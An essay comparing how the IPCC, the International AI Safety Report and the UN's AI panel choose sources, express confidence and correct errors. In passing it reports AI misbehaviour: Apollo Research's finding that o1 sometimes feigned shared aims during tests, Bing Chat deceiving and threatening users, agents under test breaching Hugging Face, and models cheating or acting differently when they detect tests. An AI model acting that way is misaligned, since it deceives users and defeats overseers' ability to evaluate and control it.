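To set a confidence level, authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They then rate agreement as low, medium or high. They combine the two ratings, without a formula, into one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Robust evidence with high agreement gives the most confidence, and limited evidence with low agreement gives the least, but authors must use their judgement for the combinations in between.

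Likelihood is the probability of a particular outcome, and each term has a range:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The likelihood ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". If authors give a likelihood without a level of confidence, readers may assume that confidence is high or very high.

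Rating likelihood and confidence on separate scales prevents the common mistake of confusing the two. One can be very confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but a guess that a new technology has a 50% chance of working by 2030 may deserve almost no confidence.

Using the IPCC's scales would have forced some harder decisions in the AI report. The International AI Safety Report calls it "very likely" that AI had contributed to the rise in phishing. On the IPCC's scale, that means a probability of at least 90%, which is a strong claim to base on sources such as Microsoft's remark that the rise "may reflect" attackers' use of AI. Medium or high confidence seems right for the claim that criminals and state-linked groups use AI, because several competing companies have documented cases. The claim that AI has increased the total damage from cyberattacks would get low confidence.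 All three claims come from the same section of the report and partly from the same companies.

Authors can still misuse a scale, and readers can misunderstand it. The 2010 review found that the IPCC's working groups had described uncertainty inconsistently, and that the second group had given high confidence to some statements with little evidence behind them. In experiments published in 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that people reading sentences from IPCC reports typically took "very likely" to mean well below 90%, even when they could consult the table. Budescu recommended printing the numbers next to the words, which would take the AI report's writers very little effort.

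### Correcting a published report

After the glacier error, the IPCC also adopted a protocol for handling errors. Anyone can report an alleged error to the secretariat, which logs it and passes it to the co-chairs of the relevant working group. If the co-chairs and the group's elected officers think it needs action, they consult the chapter's authors. If the authors agree they made a mistake, they draft a correction, and the IPCC posts it online and informs the person who reported the error.

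A dispute takes longer. If the authors deny the error, the co-chairs have two months to appoint a small review group, which has two months to respond. If that doesn't settle the matter, the IPCC's chair has another two months to appoint at least three independent experts, who also get two months. These deadlines add up to eight months, and the IPCC can still end by posting a "Contested Erratum" that records an unresolved disagreement. If a report is published once a year, its next edition might come out before this process ends.

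The protocol covers only errors that the authors could have avoided with the information available when they wrote. It does not cover later research or differences of opinion. This is a sensible line, and it sorts the problems in the 2026 AI report fairly cleanly:

- **The 77% figure** would qualify, because DARPA had already credited all the competing systems together.
- **METR's revisions of January and March 2026** would not, because METR published them after the cut-off date.
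- **The statement that the best systems had a 50% time horizon of just over two hours** probably would. METR had posted a higher figure before the cut-off.

### The UN's panel on AI

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February, from more than 2,600 applicants according to the panel's FAQ. The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs in March 2026 and published a Preliminary Report on 1 July. Their first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

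The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has also begun to publish short briefs. The first, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, came out on 21 September 2026 as an "advance unedited version" and covers the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing. The panel explains in its announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), that the brief separates what the incident shows from what more capable agents might do. Bengio drew a similar line that day between what scientists know and what they can only "plausibly" extrapolate, as reported in The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* (2026). The distinction is useful, but it has only two levels, and one covers everything from strong inference to speculation.

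The UN's AI panel has not published a rule on sources alongside its work. The Preliminary Report's account of how the panel worked covers its meetings and its members' independence. The FAQ adds that members must disclose conflicts of interest and that the UN does not review or approve the findings. Neither contains a standard for choosing sources, a policy on preprints or a definition of confidence terms. The panel may be free to write such rules itself. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical support and to stay out of the panel's working procedures.

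The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites 386 works and does not label them by type. The first 40, which mostly support the introduction and the discussion of capabilities and testing, give some idea of the panel's practice. Eight are journal articles or papers from the main programme of a conference, 11 are arXiv preprints, and seven are web pages or documents from companies. The other 14 include reports by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, data from Epoch AI and a news story.

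The news story is a Reuters report on UBS's estimate of how many people use ChatGPT. The panel states the figure as fact, as the 2025 AI report does, but unlike that report it gives a reference. By contrast, references 174 to 183, on health, education, climate and farming, are all journal articles. The types of source vary by subject, much as they do between the IPCC's working groups.

*UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026), by five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, objects that the panel warns about developers testing their own systems but relies heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. The researchers want the panel to publish its method for assessing evidence and to use calibrated terms for confidence. One of them, Virginia Dignum, supported creating the panel as a member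 of the UN advisory body that recommended it.

They are right about the missing method, but their examples are less clear-cut. The panel took its chart of test scores from Epoch AI and drew on METR for its estimates of how fast AI agents are improving. Neither organisation sells AI models, but OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, one of the three tests in the chart. A rule on sources would have to specify whether such funding makes Epoch AI's scores "developer-adjacent".

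The table compares the three bodies. "No published rule" means that the procedures and reports described here contain no such rule, though a body may have unreleased internal guidance.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Admissible sources** | Peer-reviewed work first, then other reports if the authors judge them sound; no blogs | High-quality sources, reviewed or not | No published rule |
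| **Labelling** | No flag required | Asterisk on most unreviewed company sources | None |
| **Archiving** | Copies of sources the public cannot obtain | No published rule | No published rule |
| **Confidence scale** | Five levels of confidence, plus likelihood terms with percentages | None defined | None defined |
| **Corrections** | Protocol with deadlines and public corrections | An email address for enquiries | No published rule, but a promise of regular updates |

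### A METR post and a system card under the IPCC's rules

The IPCC's rules look stronger in most rows of the table, but they would produce some odd results in AI. For example, they would exclude METR's August 2024 blog post comparing AI agents with skilled people, even though the post explains its method and its weaknesses, because the IPCC does not accept blogs. If METR had put the same text in a PDF and called it a report, IPCC authors could have considered it as the work of a research institution.

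The IPCC presumably used "blog" to mean personal commentary, and there was plenty of that on climate change by 2011. A chapter team might decide that an institute's research post isn't a blog in that sense. But the annex doesn't explicitly allow this, and METR's web address for such posts contains the word "blog".

OpenAI's system card for o1 would be eligible because the IPCC's annex accepts industry reports, but the chapter team would still have to judge its quality and validity. The team could check how OpenAI described the tests and whether that description matched Apollo Research's own account. They could not examine the training data, because the IPCC's rules on copies give reviewers access to the cited document but not to the data behind it. Teams might therefore disagree about whether to reject the card or accept it with a caveat.

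The rules therefore exclude a document from a non-profit that sells no models but may admit one from the company that sells the model being tested. If anything, the rules should admit the METR post more readily.

The confidence scale would work better for the system card than the admission rule does. In the card, Apollo Research's finding that o1 sometimes pretended during tests to share its developers' aims rests on one organisation's tests of one model. A chapter team would probably call this limited evidence and have low confidence in any general claim about AI models, but it could have high confidence that testers had seen the behaviour at least once.

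The annex also groups conference proceedings with sources outside the peer-reviewed literature. That is reasonable in many sciences, where organisers may check little more than an abstract, but in machine learning it would put a paper accepted by NeurIPS in the same category as a company's report. For example, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites both METR's March 2025 web post about its paper on time horizons and the version of the paper in the NeurIPS proceedings. The IPCC's rules would exclude the post and allow the reviewed paper, but they might not give the paper the priority due to peer-reviewed work.

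Archiving would be most useful for METR's results page, which is neither a blog post nor a finished report. The IPCC's secretariat would not store this page, because it stores only sources that the public cannot obtain. But the rule about hard copies of electronic material would apply if someone had submitted the figures for a first draft. A dated copy would show readers where the 2026 report's figure of 25 minutes came from, even though METR has since changed its test and corrected its statistics.

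The IPCC's review timetable would be much harder to adopt. Expert review takes at least six weeks, and the later review by governments and experts takes at least eight, unless the IPCC decides otherwise. To publish on 3 February 2026 after 14 weeks of review, the AI report's writers would have needed a complete first draft by late October 2025, before Google released Gemini 3 Pro. They would have needed it even earlier to have time to revise it between reviews.

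An IPCC author could not have used the sources for Bengio's late note on o3. OpenAI announced the model's scores in an online video, and the organisers of the abstract-reasoning test published theirs in a blog post. If the 2025 report had followed the IPCC's rules, its readers would have had no warning that AI had become more capable since the writers finished.

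## Criticism of the source base and the replies

Few people seem to have criticised the International AI Safety Report in print for its choice of sources. When the interim report came out, The Logic, a Canadian business publication, called it "the world's highest-stakes literature review" and noted, without criticism, that it combined peer-reviewed papers with other influential literature.

Critics have written much more about research on AI risk in general. AlgorithmWatch, in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), objects that a certain style of calculation draws attention to "imagined catastrophes with large hypothetical numbers" and away from immediate harms that are harder to quantify. This objection concerns what researchers choose to study, so it would apply equally to a peer-reviewed paper and a blog post about a distant catastrophe.

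The closest thing to a published comment on the report's rule for sources is a footnote in Rishi Bommasani's *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), where he observes that the report does not require peer review and relies on its expert authors to pick good sources. He condenses the six marks into three: originality, impact and transparency. He also calls the report the best synthesis of evidence available for AI policy, though he is an insider who has been on the writing team for all three editions. Most of the case against the sources has to come from criticism of AI research and of similar assessments, and from the report itself.

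### Differing views and the Chair's note

The "Differing views" section of the interim report has two entries, both from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, Ireland's nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel. In the first, he found the report's tone excessively negative. He feared that readers would think the outlook bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers would then take less notice of the report. In the second, he asked that future editions assess how generative AI affects the information ecosystem, education and democracy, and that they cover the range of possible regulation. He called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission.

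Neither entry mentions a source. The second is still relevant to sources, because human rights lawyers and education researchers publish in different places from machine-learning researchers, so covering their subjects would have changed the reference list. The other panel members recorded nothing, perhaps because they were satisfied, because the writers had already made the changes they wanted, or because they did not care enough to insist on a note.

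Bengio was more critical of the interim report's handling of evidence than Seoighe was. He wrote in his Chair's note that he was satisfied given the short time available, but that improvements "can and should be expected". He said the next report should cover more research, weigh it with more nuance and, in some cases, be more explicit about how compelling particular studies are, given their methods.

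That last promise matters most for unreviewed sources, because it amounts to an admission that readers of the interim report could not always tell which studies to trust. The writers have kept it in places. In the 2026 report, for example, they warn about small samples in the earlier studies of biological weapons, which is exactly what Bengio described. But many findings still appear with no comment on the study behind them.

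### Official standing for unreviewed work

An arXiv preprint has only its authors' reputations behind it. Once the International AI Safety Report cites it, its findings appear in a document with forewords by ministers and, for the 2025 edition, a number in a UK government research series. Bengio calls the report "the most rigorous assessment" of its subject available in his foreword to the 2026 edition. An official reading the report has little reason to wonder whether anyone reviewed the papers it cites. The mistaken 77% figure in the executive summary was based on a press release and a preprint.

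Citing the report can also hide whose opinion a reader is getting. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that AI's effects on society are hard to study in a laboratory, and supports this with a quotation from the interim report, credited to "Bengio et al." Stephen Casper was one of the interim report's writers. The quotation is sensible and does no harm here, but a reader would probably take it for independent support. If the quoted passage had itself relied on a preprint by one of the writers, the same view would have appeared three times, described differently each time.

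Preprints do not depend on the report for their influence, however. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024), a review of research on the harms of large AI models, found many preprints in its search results, some of which other researchers had cited extensively in both peer-reviewed articles and further preprints. Journals therefore also lend their standing to unreviewed work, and they don't mark it with an asterisk. The review advises caution even about highly cited preprints. This is a fair warning about the last of the six marks, because many people can cite a paper without checking it.

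Excluding unreviewed work has drawbacks too. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviews the field mainly through peer-reviewed papers and acknowledges in its limitations section that this "inherently excludes a significant portion" of AI safety research, including discussions on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where part of the field holds many of its debates. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote the review, later joined the writing team of the 2026 report, which does cite unreviewed work.

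Bommasani mentions a possible compromise, which is to admit a study and then grade it. Public health bodies use a system called GRADE, in which assessors give the evidence on each question one of four ratings, from high to very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. Assessors then lower the rating if the studies are biased, inconsistent or imprecise, if they measured something other than the outcome of interest, or if unfavourable results have probably gone unpublished.

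Anthropic's study of whether its model helps people acquire biological weapons shows how this would work. Even if assessors started it at a rating of high, they could mark it down because the participants worked on harmless stand-ins, the company chose what to publish, and larger studies have not yet confirmed the result. It would end up at low or very low. The report could still cite the study, and a minister could see from the rating how far to rely on it. The objection about official standing therefore applies much more strongly to how the report presents unreviewed work than to its decision to use that work.

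### Companies' evidence about their own products

Bengio kept private-sector representatives out of the drafting of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest. In the same paragraph of his note, he points out that companies do much of the research on assessing and reducing risk and that the report cites it, so the exclusion applied to drafters but not to sources. He then invited companies and civil society groups to submit evidence for the next edition. In the 2026 edition, nearly a third of the first 290 references carry the asterisk. Its acknowledgements list 18 industry reviewers and about 30 from civil society, so the companies that supply evidence now also comment on how the writers use it.

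Casper and colleagues worry more about the evidence that companies keep to themselves. In February 2023, Microsoft released Bing Chat, an assistant for browsing the web, and users found that it sometimes deceived or threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had gone wrong, which other developers could have learned from. Casper and colleagues also quote legal advice that warns companies against writing down the dangers of their products, because an opposing lawyer may later use the document in court. A company that follows this advice will have fewer documents for anyone to cite. The asterisk does not reveal this missing evidence, because it marks only what a company decided to release.

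A blogger has made nearly the opposite complaint about a different publication, the Preliminary Report of the UN panel that Bengio co-chairs. flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI* criticizes a box on dangerous cyber capabilities for relying on a "vendor citation circle". The box's claims about Anthropic's Mythos model rest on two Anthropic pages and a Mozilla post by a participant in Anthropic's Glasswing project. According to the blog, the panel cited no independent critics and missed even Anthropic's own update from May. The post's tone is hostile, but readers can check its complaint against the report's reference list, which they can't do with most criticism in this area.

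In the Bing Chat case, a company had reason to hide a danger, while in the Mythos case a company is suspected of advertising one, because a model that can break into computers is also an impressive product. Since companies may understate or overstate dangers, readers can't correct for the bias by always adjusting in the same direction. When a developer announces that its tests could not rule out help for novices with biological weapons, readers can't tell from the document whether the developer is being candid, cautious or boastful.

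Replacing company documents with peer-reviewed papers would only partly reduce companies' influence on the evidence, because companies also publish peer-reviewed papers and fund academics. Casper and colleagues note that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS in 2023. They also cite a study by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, which found that a large majority of computer science professors at four leading North American universities had at some time worked for big technology companies or taken money from them. The share elsewhere may well be lower. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence that people submit to US regulators, treats such funding as part of a wider concern about "information capture", in which regulated companies gain control over decisions through the volume and technical complexity of the information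 they provide.

The affiliations printed on a paper also do not reliably show its authors' commercial ties. Casper and colleagues examine *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024), a statement by Bommasani and 16 other academics. They report that five of the 17 had commercial ties that the statement did not disclose. One was a vice president at Meta and the others had co-founded AI or data companies. The academics later added a line acknowledging that several of them had unlisted affiliations, without naming any.

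This statement would get no asterisk under the International AI Safety Report's own rule. The company share is zero by the printed affiliations and 5 out of 17 (29%) by Casper and colleagues' account, which is still well under half. Two of the five, Percy Liang and Gaël Varoquaux, were senior advisers to the interim report, which lists Liang under Stanford University and Varoquaux under a French public research institute. The secretariat may have held fuller declarations, since the ground rules ask for transparency about contributors' interests. But a rule that counts affiliations can miss company ties that people choose not to print.

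Company evidence about misuse has no substitute, so the most practical remedy is to name the company in the sentence every time.

### Institutes that write the report and appear in it

Bengio and colleagues list 33 writers for the 2026 report, not counting the Chair. Fourteen give a university as their affiliation, and five give a public or academic research body, such as Inria in France. Two are independent. The other 12 come from think tanks and specialist institutes, including Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research. No writer lists a developer of leading AI models as an employer.

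The Carnegie Endowment, the Centre for the Governance of AI, SaferAI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Alan Turing Institute each had someone on the writing team and reviewed the draft. At Carnegie, Scott Singer was a writer and Jane Munga a senior adviser. The think tank's web page for the report, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Singer and Munga, 2026), lists only these two as authors, so a visitor who knew nothing else would think Carnegie had written the report.

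Davidson and Ho are good test cases because both also appear in the reference lists. The 2026 report cites Davidson for the Forethought study in its box on tampering. Ho co-wrote, with five others, the paper on whether developers will run out of training text. Epoch AI as a whole accounts for an eighth of the sources in the part on capabilities.

The order of events favours an innocent explanation, that the project recruited Ho and Davidson because they knew the subject. The interim report cited Ho for a 2022 conference paper on trends in computing power, and Davidson for a 2023 Epoch AI report on improving models without expensive retraining. Neither man was a writer of that edition. Ho joined for the 2025 report and Davidson for the 2026 report.

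University researchers do the same thing. Among the first 55 references in the interim report, at least six have the Chair or a member of the writing group as an author:

- Bengio's own article in *Nature* on deep learning
- a paper on AI weapons co-written by Shayne Longpre
- the paper on computing power, which Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI wrote with Ho and others
- Bommasani's study of how AI models and products depend on each other
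- two papers on common sense in language models co-written by Yejin Choi

Most of these are unrelated to policy institutes. If the interim report had been barred from citing its writers' work, it would have had to discuss deep learning without one of the field's best-known papers.

The overlap does show that some writers had a personal interest in how the report treated certain sources. A person who has spent a year on a study is poorly placed to decide whether it "discusses possible objections to its claims in good faith". Readers get no warning of this, because the asterisk in the 2026 list concerns companies and no mark identifies sources produced by the report's own writers.

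The report does not state who drafted which passage, so a colleague may have added the citations to Davidson's and Ho's work. The citations don't show that the work is weak or that the writers passed over something better. To establish that, someone would have to pick a topic, search the literature independently and compare the results with the reference list, and nobody seems to have done so.

The overlap matters more for some kinds of source than for others. Epoch AI's figures on computing power come from a public dataset, so a sceptic can check and dispute individual entries, and the writers had no comparable collection to use instead. The Forethought study is an argument about what might happen, which readers have to judge for themselves, so it matters more that they know who made it.

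Three of the institutes, Epoch AI, Apollo Research and the Centre for the Governance of AI, have received grants from the same funder, Coefficient Giving, which supports work on AI risk and was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. It has close ties to effective altruism, the movement that AlgorithmWatch blames for much of the attention to distant catastrophes. Although a grant does not dictate a finding, agreement among the three is weaker confirmation if the same funder chose to support them all, perhaps because it already found their approach convincing.

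The circle may be small, but some members doubt the value of others' work. Sayash Kapoor, a writer of the 2026 report, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, have argued in their book *AI Snake Oil* that estimating the probability of catastrophe from advanced AI "is not meaningful". Davidson and Hadshar work at an institute that studies such scenarios.

### Missing disciplines, languages and regions

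Seoighe's request for more coverage of society had some effect. In his Chair's note, Bengio promised fuller treatment of the environment and of the "AI Divide", or unequal access to AI's benefits. But the 2026 report has a narrower scope. Computer Weekly noticed that it only touches on discrimination and social bias, which the 2025 report had discussed in detail. The 2025 report also called a participatory approach with many perspectives essential to reducing bias, while the 2026 report discusses participation mainly as a benefit of models that anyone can download and adapt.

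Bengio and colleagues reply that they narrowed the scope after what they call extensive consultation, partly to avoid duplicating the UN's scientific panel on AI. A report on emerging risks will naturally cite fewer sociologists and lawyers than a broader one. This is a reasonable defence of the choice of subjects, but the 2026 report still has sections on manipulation, labour markets and human autonomy, where psychologists, economists and philosophers have at least as much to contribute as computer scientists.

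Language is harder to assess. All of the first 55 references in the interim report have English titles. Several are by researchers at Chinese companies and universities, including Alibaba's report on its Qwen models, so the list is less Western than it looks. But it reflects what Chinese researchers write for an international audience, which may differ from what they write for their own government. The review of foundation-model harms had the same restriction but, unlike the introductions to the International AI Safety Report, disclosed it along with its dates and search method.

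The writers come from a small part of the world. In 2026, the only one whose listed employer is clearly outside Europe and North America is Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing. The advisory panel is much broader, with nominees from Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and other countries, and the reviewers include the African Centre for Technology Studies and Digital Umuganda, a Rwandan company. Panel members and reviewers can point out what a draft has missed, but they see it only after the writers have chosen the literature and built the argument around it.

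Casper and colleagues explain why this could affect the findings as well as the author list. Western research on fairness in AI tends to concentrate on race and gender. India has 22 official languages and a history of caste and serious religious conflict. A test designed in California will probably not cover any of these. A model could pass every fairness test in the literature and still treat people of different castes unequally.

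According to Computer Weekly, the 2026 report calls for more research on how risks vary between regions, especially in Asia, Africa and Latin America. The call may be justified, but without a search in other languages, a question that nobody has studied looks the same as one that has been studied in Portuguese or Indonesian. The search may have covered such languages, and a sentence describing it would show whether it did.

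### Can a standard of evidence be too strict?

All four objections would lead the writers to use fewer or better sources. Casper and colleagues make the opposite complaint about AI policy as a whole. They accept that evidence is indispensable, but argue that demanding too much of it before acting will leave some risks neglected and benefit the companies that governments might regulate.

They first argue that the existing evidence is a biased sample. Companies disclose selectively. Researchers study what is easy to measure, so a language model's openly racist statements get more attention than its subtler associations. Evidence from past events also leaves out disasters that have yet to happen. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth, and those successes had encouraged engineers to discount the warnings. A government that waits for evidence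 of a problem will therefore wait longest for evidence of problems that companies conceal, that are hard to measure or that have no precedent.

Casper and colleagues also argue that tobacco and fossil fuel companies have previously called for more research to delay regulation. They print three similar-sounding quotations without attribution and invite readers to guess which come from today's debate on AI. One is from a doctor testifying on tobacco in 1965, one is from members of the US Congress writing about an AI bill in 2024, and one is from a 1990 paper against action on climate change.

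The resemblance to the tobacco industry's arguments doesn't prove that someone is stalling, because a person who sincerely thought the evidence inadequate would use the same words. The tobacco industry was also denying evidence that existed, since the US Surgeon General had concluded by 1965 that smoking causes lung cancer. For several of the most serious risks from AI, the evidence is thin by the report's own account. The tobacco history is a good reason to ask who benefits from a call for more research, but it doesn't show whether more research is needed.

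The best part of the argument is its distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. Process regulation governs how they do it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Casper and colleagues concede that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

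They list 15 measures of this kind, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had adopted nine in full and five in part. The UK, which commissioned the International AI Safety Report and hosts part of its secretariat, had adopted one, a government institute to study the risks.

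Casper and colleagues mainly criticize the 2024 statement by Bommasani and others, which did not disclose affiliations. The statement's central sentence is narrower than their criticism suggests. In it, Bommasani and others ask for "a high evidentiary standard" only if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", and they warn that major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks may do more harm than good. Requiring a company to report incidents is hardly a highly committal policy, so both groups could support it. Casper and colleagues make a stronger point when they complain that the statement's milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks, are too vague for anyone to know when policymakers have reached them.

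By the summer of 2025, the two positions had moved closer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written for the state's governor, counted modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as evidence alongside harms that had already happened. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in July, argued that policy must draw on evidence and also help to generate it. It suggested that policymakers look for ways to speed up research where experts disagree about a risk. Casper and colleagues had asked for much the same thing five months earlier. In September, California passed a law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and that protects whistleblowers.

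Some rules fall between the two kinds, and these remain in dispute. Suppose a law forbids a company to release a model until an independent assessor has examined it. This is formally a process rule, but if there are few qualified assessors and each examination takes three months, it also delays the product, and a small company may not survive the delay. Casper and colleagues reply that large developers have already publicly promised to carry out risk assessments, and that process rules are usually far less burdensome than substantive ones. They call the downside of registration "practically negligible". They may be right, but they give no estimate of the burden, which is a surprising omission in a paper about evidence.

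Contributors to the report are on both sides of the dispute. Casper and Bommasani were writers of all three editions, and Casper and colleagues thank Bommasani in their acknowledgements for discussions. At least eight of the 20 people who wrote the *Science* article have been writers of the report or senior advisers to it. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, Bommasani described the report as the starting point for bringing credible evidence together. People who disagree about how much evidence a law requires have therefore been able to agree on a document that collects the evidence and recommends no laws.

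A strict rule on sources would have drawn the International AI Safety Report into the dispute over what counts as rigorous evidence. In his paper on NeurIPS, Bommasani defines such evidence as the product of methods that are "transparent, replicable, and methodologically sound". Outsiders cannot repeat most of the tests in a system card, because they lack the early version of the model, the unpublished questions or both. If the report included only evidence that met this definition, a company could keep an awkward finding out by withholding the details needed to repeat the test. The rule would then reward secrecy, as Casper and colleagues fear.

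Timing is another reason to use sources that were not peer-reviewed. At the launch of the 2026 report, Bengio told Transformer that a number of concerns "were only theoretical until this year". He was referring to early signs of deception and cheating by advanced models, and to models that behave differently when they detect a test. If the report had been limited to reviewed and replicated studies, most of this evidence would probably have had to be left to a later edition.
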